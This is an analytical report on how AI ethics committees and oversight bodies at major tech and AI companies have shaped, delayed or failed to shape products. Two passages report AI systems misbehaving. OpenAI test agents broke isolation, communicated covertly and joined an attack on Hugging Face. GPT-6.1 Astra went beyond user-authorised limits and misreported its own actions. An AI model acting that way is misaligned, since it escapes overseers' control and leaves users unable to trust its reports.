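In 2021 Google had at least three internal review committees. Two belonged to its cloud business. One, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who reviewed possible deals. The other, Iced Tea, was examining a product already on the market. The Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, made decisions for the whole company. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, co-chaired that company's AI Ethics Board, which consisted of about 20 department leaders.

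Reuters described these committees' refusals as vetoes, so the refusals seem to have been binding within each company. Committee members were senior enough to enforce a refusal, which is an advantage over an outside board. But many members also ran parts of the business.

Reuters did not describe a formal appeal at Google or IBM either.

### The refusals on record

The table lists the main decisions the three companies have made public, including two that restricted or withdrew a product rather than refusing a request.

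| Company and year | Request or product | Decision | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | Face recognition on police patrol cameras | Refused | Microsoft |
| Google, 2020 | AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | Refused, with all similar deals | Google's ethics staff; an internal policy quoted by Reuters |
| Google, 2020 | New services that read emotions | Held back | Google's ethics staff |
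| IBM, 2020 | Face recognition adapted to spot fevers and masks | Refused | Co-chair of IBM's board |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Custom Neural Voice | Released with restrictions | Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Reading emotions and other traits from faces | Withdrawn from its Azure Face service | Microsoft; customers could see the change |

All six accounts come mainly from the companies. Reuters interviewed the people in charge of AI ethics, who had an interest in showing that their committees mattered. Reuters did not name the financial firm or IBM's client, so neither could confirm or dispute the story.

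Google's lending decision is fairly well documented. Its cloud business expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. In September 2020 it began considering a financial firm's idea of using AI in lending decisions. The Lemonaid committee voted unanimously against the idea in October because the system would have to learn from past lending and might repeat past discrimination. The committee then told sales staff to skip every deal involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

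Google's committee refused a specific request on a known date, despite a commercial reason to accept it. Google's lawyers might have stopped the deal anyway, because American law prohibits racial and sex discrimination in lending. The committee also meant its refusal to be temporary, and told the sales team that it hoped to offer credit products once research on bias had caught up. The client could still take its idea to another supplier, so Google's refusal does not show that nobody built the product.

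The voice software is better evidence that a review changed a product, because the restrictions applied to something customers bought. Microsoft's panel spent more than two years weighing benefits, such as giving impaired people a voice, against dangers such as political deepfakes. When the company fully released the software in February 2021, it required proof of the speaker's consent, and trained staff had to approve each purchase. AT&T used it to let store visitors talk with Bugs Bunny. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to restrict the software, since a widely reported deepfake would have hurt its business. The company has not published its plan from before the review, so it is hard to know which restrictions its engineers would have added anyway.

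Microsoft later used the same approach in other products. In 2022 it announced similar limits on its face recognition services. When it added speech to its Copilot assistant in 2024, it built in a check that blocks any voice too different from the ones users can choose, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

Google and Microsoft both restricted software meant to read emotions from faces. Google's top council blocked new services of this kind in 2020, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. But Google had already released a service in 2015 that sorted photos of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Google's Iced Tea committee put that service under review in 2021, more than a year after the company began blocking new ones.

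In June 2022 Microsoft retired the Azure Face features that inferred people's emotions and traits such as gender and age. New customers could not use these features from then on, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023, as Brandon How reported in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*. Microsoft said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that such inferences may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. It credited experts "inside and outside the company", so its reviewers may have been acting on criticism that was already widespread.

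Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* also noted that the withdrawal covered only Azure Face, and that Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions. Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people, kept the feature, according to an article carried by Canal Meio. There is a good case for that exception, since a blind person may want to know whether a friend is smiling, but the scientific objection applies to the app as well.

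IBM's board refused to approve face recognition for detecting fevers and masks. It decided that people could do the checks instead, which would be less intrusive because nobody would keep photos for an AI database. IBM dropped its face recognition service some months later, so the refusal may partly reflect doubts about that business.

Internal review also misses problems. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text software from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. In response, Microsoft admitted that its own testing had not covered enough of the ways people speak, hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data. It later wrote the lesson into its internal rules.

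Most of these examples are several years old. More recently, Google held an ethics review before leaving the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in 2026. It accepted classified military work soon afterwards, so an internal committee that can stop one project may have little influence on the company's larger strategy.

### What 1,900 cases can show

Microsoft publishes counts of its sensitive-use reviews. It handled more than 200 between July 2019 and January 2021, or roughly 130 a year. Its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* gave a total of over 900 since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The September 2026 report puts the total at over 1,900, with more than 450 in the year to June 2026.

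The types of cases have also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, accounted for nearly 70 percent of cases in 2023 and 77 percent in 2024. In the latest year, more than 30 percent involved AI agents or other software that acts with some independence. Nearly 30 percent involved systems Microsoft was building for particular customers. About a fifth of those were for health care and the life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

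These figures measure the reviewers' workload, not what they achieved. Microsoft sorts the cases by technology and industry but does not say how many ended in refusal, redesign or approval without changes. The published totals fit a hypothetical refusal rate of one in 100, which would mean about 19 projects stopped since 2019, as well as a rate of one in ten, which would mean about 190. The growth in cases is also hard to interpret, because Microsoft now makes far more AI products than it did in 2019.

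A count of refusals would still understate the committee's influence. A salesperson who knows that Microsoft won't put face recognition on police patrol cameras has no reason to submit the idea again, so refusals may fall as staff learn the rules.

Microsoft's reports illustrate the process with products it later released, such as Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers saw a risk that the draft would include findings that weren't in the scan report. The feature is therefore off by default, and the radiologist must approve a draft before it can enter a patient's record. Microsoft links these safeguards to requirements from the sensitive-use team, which is more specific than a general claim of influence. But hospitals would probably have insisted on a doctor's approval anyway.

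Another example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. It asks for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It also refuses to judge an individual employee's performance, which is the more interesting safeguard because some managers would probably have paid for that feature. Microsoft doesn't say whether its reviewers asked for this or the product team had already planned it.

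### The staff who measure problems

Review committees rely on other employees to find problems and check that product teams follow the conditions. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted 26 interviews with people in these jobs between February and July 2023, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The participants were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States, and 18 of them worked at five companies with at least 80,000 employees. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and recommendations from other participants. They did not name the companies, so their findings can't be attributed to Google, Microsoft or IBM.

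The participants had much more control over measuring a problem than fixing it. Measurement seldom interferes with a product team's plans, but a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

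Mandatory reviews helped. At some companies, the ethics staff began with a voluntary review, improved it, and then got senior managers to require it. Product teams came to expect the review and thought about possible harms earlier. Even so, many participants had little idea what product teams did with their analysis. One team had no access to the version of a product that customers used, so it had to write its own programs to collect data from it.

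Several participants accepted this division of labor. They thought their job was to provide good information and that product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness, should decide. That view is reasonable, but under this arrangement a company can employ skilled ethics staff and still ignore most of what they find.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics work rarely gets done unless it helps the company obey the law, improve the product or deal with a public crisis. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to help people take part in civic life, but the product team was skeptical because this "little sliver of content" would not advance its main goals. Staff on other teams had to drop work on explaining AI decisions to users when their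 managers moved them to legal compliance.

The public refusals fit this description fairly well. Biased lending, wrongful arrests and faked voices all carry a risk of legal trouble or scandal. It is harder to find a case where one of the three companies gave up a profitable, clearly lawful product that harmed only a few people and attracted little attention.

The study is limited evidence about the committees themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy staff, and a committee of executives can order changes that an engineer can only suggest. The participants may also have remembered being overruled more clearly than being wrong, and product managers might describe the same disputes differently.

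Ali and colleagues (2023) found that employees who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. Product launches, numerical targets and frequent reorganizations made it harder to get colleagues to listen. A procedure like Microsoft's starts with an employee's report, so if reporting a project could damage someone's career, the committee may never see the cases it most needs to review.

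### Cuts, and the move into product teams

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, March 2023) reported the cuts just as public figures were calling for a pause in AI development. Ahlawat and colleagues were conducting their interviews at the time, and several participants were worried about their jobs. One said that a team's work "can be wiped out overnight". Another said that the company had laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

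The companies usually reply that the work has moved into product teams. Microsoft has long favored this arrangement, with its Champs in engineering and sales departments and a central office that writes the rules. It also said that its responsible AI staff grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*. This growth is consistent with the earlier report of cuts, since a company can close a team that used to challenge its designs and still employ more people on responsible AI overall.

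The interviews give some support to the companies' argument. Ethics staff who worked inside product or engineering departments learned about new plans earlier and could prioritize better. They could also build fairness tests into the tools engineers already used, so nobody had to ask for a separate test each time.

But someone who works inside a product team may answer to the manager whose launch they would have to delay. Participants also described product teams that made ethical decisions without consulting the specialists. Ethics staff had to redo some of the fixes because they did not address the cause of the problem. And if senior leaders expect product teams to handle ethics while product managers look to senior leaders, as many did in the study by Smith, Luka and colleagues, nobody may make the difficult decisions.

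Microsoft kept its central review through the 2023 cuts, and the yearly caseload has grown by about half since. In the year to June 2026, the company also checked nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a separate process. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and their answers determine which requirements apply. Microsoft has added quality checks because a team rushing to launch could understate its product's risks.

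## Advisers and oversight bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each given some formal power to people who are at least partly outside management, unlike the review committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM. A committee of directors can halt OpenAI's releases, a trust appoints most of Anthropic's board, and an outside board decides whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI also has a council of experts that can only advise, and its members opposed a product the chief executive had already announced.

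### The expert council and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of specialists in fields such as mental health and child development to help it define healthy use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), that it would remain responsible for its decisions, so the council can only advise.

OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally while developing parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress, and OpenAI credits them with the caring tone of those messages. In February 2026 the company announced a feature, developed with the council and a network of doctors, that would let adults name a trusted contact (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). The council's influence is easier to see in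 the wording of the messages to parents than in the decision to send them, because OpenAI has faced lawsuits over harm to young users and so had strong reasons to build parental controls anyway.

Adult mode, a feature that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, was a harder test of the advisers' influence because OpenAI wanted to build it and they opposed it. Chief executive Sam Altman announced it on X without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

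OpenAI briefed the council on its progress in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to use it. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

OpenAI kept working on its adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By mid-March the company had postponed the launch indefinitely, but said adult mode was still coming.

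The earlier plan was public and the advice was specific, so this case has more of the necessary evidence than most. But OpenAI also had a technical reason to wait. At one point its age-detection system classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. The council had predicted that minors would get in, but OpenAI's engineers could have found the fault by testing their own software.

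The council's other objection would apply even with perfect age checks, because adults can also become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI reportedly planned to leave out pornographic audio, images and video, but text alone may create the attachment the members feared. Dropping adult mode or redesigning it to prevent dependence would have been better evidence of the council's influence. As of March, OpenAI had delayed the product without accepting the council's main argument against it.

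### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has binding power. It took its current form in October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. A nonprofit still appoints the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, reviewed those concessions in September.

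One concession requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Another makes the committee part of the nonprofit. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release.

The committee has used this authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

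Kolter had an interest in showing that his committee worked, but he said this in court. Very few ethics bodies have used a formal power to delay a product, as he says his committee did. But the public does not know which two models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could mean a week's wait for a missing test report or three months spent fixing a dangerous fault. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the delays changed the models themselves.

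Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging but doubted that the committee was independent enough. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second such director by late October 2026 and had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

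The committee's resources are another weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

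### The attack that began before release

A power that a board uses mainly at launch may not prevent harm during testing. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved models that OpenAI was still testing. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages since May. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

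Refusing to release a model would not have prevented this. But the committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have demanded stricter isolation or a halt to the tests if it had known about the earlier incidents. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

OpenAI's written rules were also out of date. The company last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. Nor did it specify safeguards for a model with "critical" abilities, the highest risk category. OpenAI had planned to write those safeguards before any model reached that level, but its Astra model reached it in cybersecurity before they were written, according to Not For Private Gain. In August the company promised to update the framework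 and took steps to slow its training in the meantime. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, starting with the sandboxes meant to contain models during research.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been preparing to launch it in October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

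*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes two reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The new model did worse than its predecessor in a test of whether it stayed within the limits of what users had authorized, and in a test of how it reported the actions it had taken. These faults are more serious together, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model went too far.

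OpenAI planned a launch, found specific problems and changed its plan within a month of the expected date. This decision is better documented than either of the two delays Kolter mentioned, and it can't have been one of them because he testified four months earlier. But the evidence came from internal safety tests, and it is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee had any part in the decision.

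The committee could have mattered in several ways. It may have reviewed the results and asked for the delay. Managers may have shelved the model before it reached the committee, leaving nothing to halt. Or they may have expected a refusal and decided not to ask. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires it to publish a yearly report on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October. An account of who reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra, and when, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

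OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold the model back. Few companies would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack would have been very damaging. Waiting also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, since the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for an improved model.

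By then OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026, less than a year after joining. Hers was one of several prominent departures as concerns about safety grew (The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026)). Such a short stay gives an ethics chief little time to follow a product from its first plans to its release. People resign for many reasons, though, so her departure doesn't show that the company ignored her advice. Leading researchers may have more influence than anyone with "ethics" in their title. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), citing Axios, describes how they push executives toward stronger safety measures at companies that compete fiercely to employ them.

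### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with power over its board. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it elects was to rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, until they made up a majority of the board.

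Directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold most of the seats on the company's board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). This is a stronger position than DeepMind's founders obtained from Google, since a board majority can set company policy and replace the chief executive.

The trust does not review models itself, so its influence depends on how the directors it appoints vote. Those directors might be more willing than investors' representatives to delay a profitable product, and the trustees can replace one who disappoints them, though that is a slow and drastic way to object to a single release. Directors can also disagree with the trustees who appointed them, and they have many other matters to deal with, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms.

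In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company does little to slow the rest. But a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult, and Anthropic has given itself more freedom to continue in those circumstances.

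Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, changes needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. If the company followed that procedure, the trustees had a chance to comment on the February decision. But the duty to consult them doesn't show what they advised or whether Anthropic changed the text in response. Since at least July, the trust's appointees have also had enough votes to restore the commitments, so they share responsibility for the current policy.

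Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but do not name any product or policy that it changed. They object that it "operates in near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders should be able to correct the trust because it was an experiment. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders can't tell how large that majority must be, or how easily Anthropic's biggest investors could assemble it.

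Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the trust as an example of accountability, but wrote in June 2026 that the industry should keep looking for "mechanisms that go further". Anthropic has also published a "constitution", a set of principles for Claude. Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's Oversight Board, has criticized the constitution for having no means of enforcement. The trust could in theory enforce it by appointing directors who insist on following it, but users would find it hard to know whether the directors had done so.

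### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta's Oversight Board has much narrower power than Anthropic's trust but a far better public record. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018 amid criticism of its handling of hate speech and personal data. The board took its first cases in October 2020. It had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

When the board takes a case, it decides whether a post should stay up or come down, and Meta must comply. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or software. Meta has 60 days to respond to a recommendation but can reject it.

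In a case from the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta had treated the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", as a threat against the country's supreme leader. The Oversight Board concluded that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Its ruling bound Meta only on the post in question, but the company also agreed to allow the slogan in the context of the protests. Posts containing it then rose by 29 percent across the Instagram accounts studied, according to the board's December 2025 report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

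In the same report, the board wrote that Meta had implemented 75 percent of its more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, give roughly the same figure but specify that it includes recommendations Meta adopted only in part. The figure also counts a clearer sentence in a rulebook the same as new software. It is still better evidence than most companies provide, because Meta has to supply proof and the board's own data team assesses it.

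### A new way to appeal

In 2021 the board considered a satirical meme that Meta had removed under its hate speech rules. People often repeat hateful language to mock or condemn it, and a moderator who sees only the post can miss that intent. The board asked Meta to let users explain in their appeals that a post was satire or was meant to raise awareness, and this recommendation led to a feature that many people use.

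Meta introduced an option for users to add an explanation to their appeals between August and November 2023. In February 2024, people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules submitted more than 7 million appeals, and 80 percent of those appeals included an explanation. Meta later extended the option to all its content rules.

The board had asked for this feature more than two years before users got it, so the order of events supports its claim to have influenced the product. The European Union's Digital Services Act is another possible explanation. In August 2023 it began to require the largest platforms to let people contest removals easily and support their complaints with reasons. The law may have led Meta to act sooner or to offer the feature more widely. But the board made its request before the law passed and identified satire as the problem. The usage figures show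 that people wanted to explain themselves, but not how often an explanation changed the outcome.

The table lists this feature with other requests from the board's report.

| What the board asked for | What Meta did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Let users add context to appeals | Added the option in 2023 | 80 percent used it in more than 7 million appeals in one month |
| Stop wrongly removing posts about breast cancer | Built software that better recognizes such posts | 1,000 more posts went to human reviewers in 28 days |
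| Find milder penalties for rule-breaking | Offered a short lesson after a first minor violation | Nearly 3 million users started the lesson in three months |
| Label AI-generated content | Added "AI info" labels | Facebook users saw 360 million labeled items in 29 days |
| Publish data on how accurately Meta enforces its rule on violence and incitement | Did not provide the data | None |

Meta had its own reasons to make some of these changes. Other companies were also labeling AI-generated content, and Meta gained nothing from wrongly removing posts about cancer. But Meta credits the board with some improvements. Louise Turner (2026), writing for the company in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, said it had followed the board's guidance in telling users more clearly when it removes a post because of a formal government report. Over one year, the share of these users it notified rose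 by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

Meta refused to publish its accuracy data. The data would help outsiders judge whether mistakes like the one over the Iranian slogan were rare or common, which would make it easier to criticize Meta. The company can accept three-quarters of the board's recommendations and still reject some that would expose it to the most criticism.

### The limits of the board's independence

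The Oversight Board's binding power applies to very few disputes. By July 2026 it had issued a little over 200 decisions in more than five years, while Meta received 7 million appeals under a single rule in one month. Decisions can take months, as *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* points out, and by then most people have stopped paying attention to the post. The same article argues that Meta has always controlled how much influence the board has.

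One case often leads the board to make a recommendation that affects millions of posts, but Meta can reject it, so the board has the least binding power over the decisions that could most affect products. It also has no authority to stop a new feature. In late 2025, Meta asked the board for advice on bringing Community Notes, which lets users add context to other people's posts, to more countries. This gave the board a chance to influence a product before its wider release, but only as an adviser.

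A Just Security commentary that favors independent oversight lists the Oversight Board's origin within Meta among the board's flaws. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust and can't take money back because it dislikes a ruling, and members serve fixed terms. These safeguards are stronger than those of Axon's board or DeepMind's health reviewers, but the board relies on Meta for much of its information, and its funding is secure only through 2027. The board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

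### An open letter to AI developers

The Oversight Board has started to look beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published research suggesting that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described this as an attempt to extend the board's influence. On October 1 the board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), which opens with their own warnings to policymakers and the public.

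In July, Yoshino and Lemos had proposed that AI companies set up bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms. A company could remove them only for cause and could not withdraw their funding. It would have to obey their rulings and respond publicly to their advice. OpenAI's committee has the binding power they proposed, but the public learned of its two formal delays from a trial. Anthropic's trust can change who runs the company, but it does not publish reasoned decisions about particular models.

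An oversight body would find an AI model harder to judge than a social media post. Meta can restore a post within minutes if its Oversight Board disagrees with the removal, but a company can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them. The evidence about a model may also include security flaws that nobody should publish, and companies now release new versions weeks apart. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that the technical questions differ, but they argue that AI and social media raise the same underlying problem of how to constrain private companies with great power over the public.

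The board would also gain from being right about this, because working with another company could bring it new funding and more credibility while Meta seems to be reconsidering the relationship. As of the board's December 2025 report, no other social media platform had adopted the board's model.

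## Product changes that came from other pressures

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or restricted sales of face recognition to American police within four days in June 2020, during protests over police violence. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after a newspaper investigation, and in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove a supplier's limits on military AI. Ethics bodies had at most a small part in these decisions, so the cases suggest what other pressures can do on their own.

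### The face recognition withdrawals of June 2020

Researchers and campaigners had criticized the technology for more than two years by then. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photo, including IBM's and Microsoft's. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. That July the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to compare members of Congress with arrest photos, and it falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the group had used the default confidence setting of 80 percent, when police should use 99. The company kept selling the service to police despite objections from some employees and shareholders.

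A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020. On June 8, with protests across the country, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. He opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling and called for a national debate on whether police should use it. Two days later Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, to give Congress time to write rules. On June 11 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed it.

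The protests most likely led the companies to restrict face recognition, since the evidence of errors was old and none of them announced a new test result that week. Legislation is a weaker explanation. Krishna addressed his letter to the sponsors of a police reform bill that would have restricted face recognition on body-camera footage, but the companies kept their restrictions even though the bill never became law. After IBM acted, its competitors also had to explain why they had not.

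Of the three companies, Amazon made the clearest change to a product in use, because its moratorium applied to existing police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments, and it had already turned down a California force, so it lost no current customers by making its pledge.

IBM has since presented the withdrawal as an example of its AI Ethics Board at work, and says the board had already rejected using the technology for fever and mask checks. But Krishna's letter did not mention the board, and IBM has not published any dated advice from the board to leave the business. The board may have prepared the company to act quickly, but IBM seems unlikely to have withdrawn in the second week of June without the protests.

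The restrictions have lasted, with exceptions. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. In 2024 Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to ban American police departments from using it for face recognition. In 2023, however, IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office that included face matching for police and immigration staff. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI never stopped selling face recognition to American police.

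### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. According to the reporters' sources, the unit had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

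Employees had been protesting for months before this. In April, two of them interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event to protest its work for the Israeli military, and the company fired them. In May, the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, protesters set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied Smith's office. Police arrested people at both protests, and the company fired more employees.

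Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. On September 25, Smith announced that the company had disabled a set of cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defense ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, and he thanked the newspaper. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not read the unit's files, out of respect for customer privacy.

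The article seems to have mattered more than the protests, because months of protest had not produced this result and Microsoft acted 50 days after publication. But employees had made the contract a public problem, and a company under less pressure might have taken longer or looked less closely. Microsoft's terms also mattered because they already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The reporters gave the company evidence that a specific customer was breaking that rule, which a general demand to leave Israel could not provide.

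Smith described the work of lawyers and managers but mentioned no role for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Employees may not have considered storing phone recordings a "sensitive use" of AI that they had to report. The scandal led Microsoft to change its review process that November. It gave employees a new way to report concerns about how customers use its technology and promised closer human rights checks before some contracts.

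Microsoft disabled only some services and kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. By the end of 2025 it had not announced restoring them. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If they were right, the surveillance continued without Microsoft.

### Anthropic's two limits

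American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

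At first, Pentagon officials did not treat the two limits as a danger. They gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month investigation and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, they told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the kind of term that Secretary Hegseth would order in January 2026 for every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

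In his emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mostly practical reasons for limiting Claude's use in autonomous warfare and surveillance. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the company told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it probably would not have decided the matter on test results alone.

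The Pentagon mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. Its officials also feared depending on a company that might object in the middle of an operation. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. An Anthropic executive later asked the software company Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, according to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic called the question routine. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, was alarmed to find the military "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

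Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Having to call would be a serious handicap in combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the limits. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the January operation.

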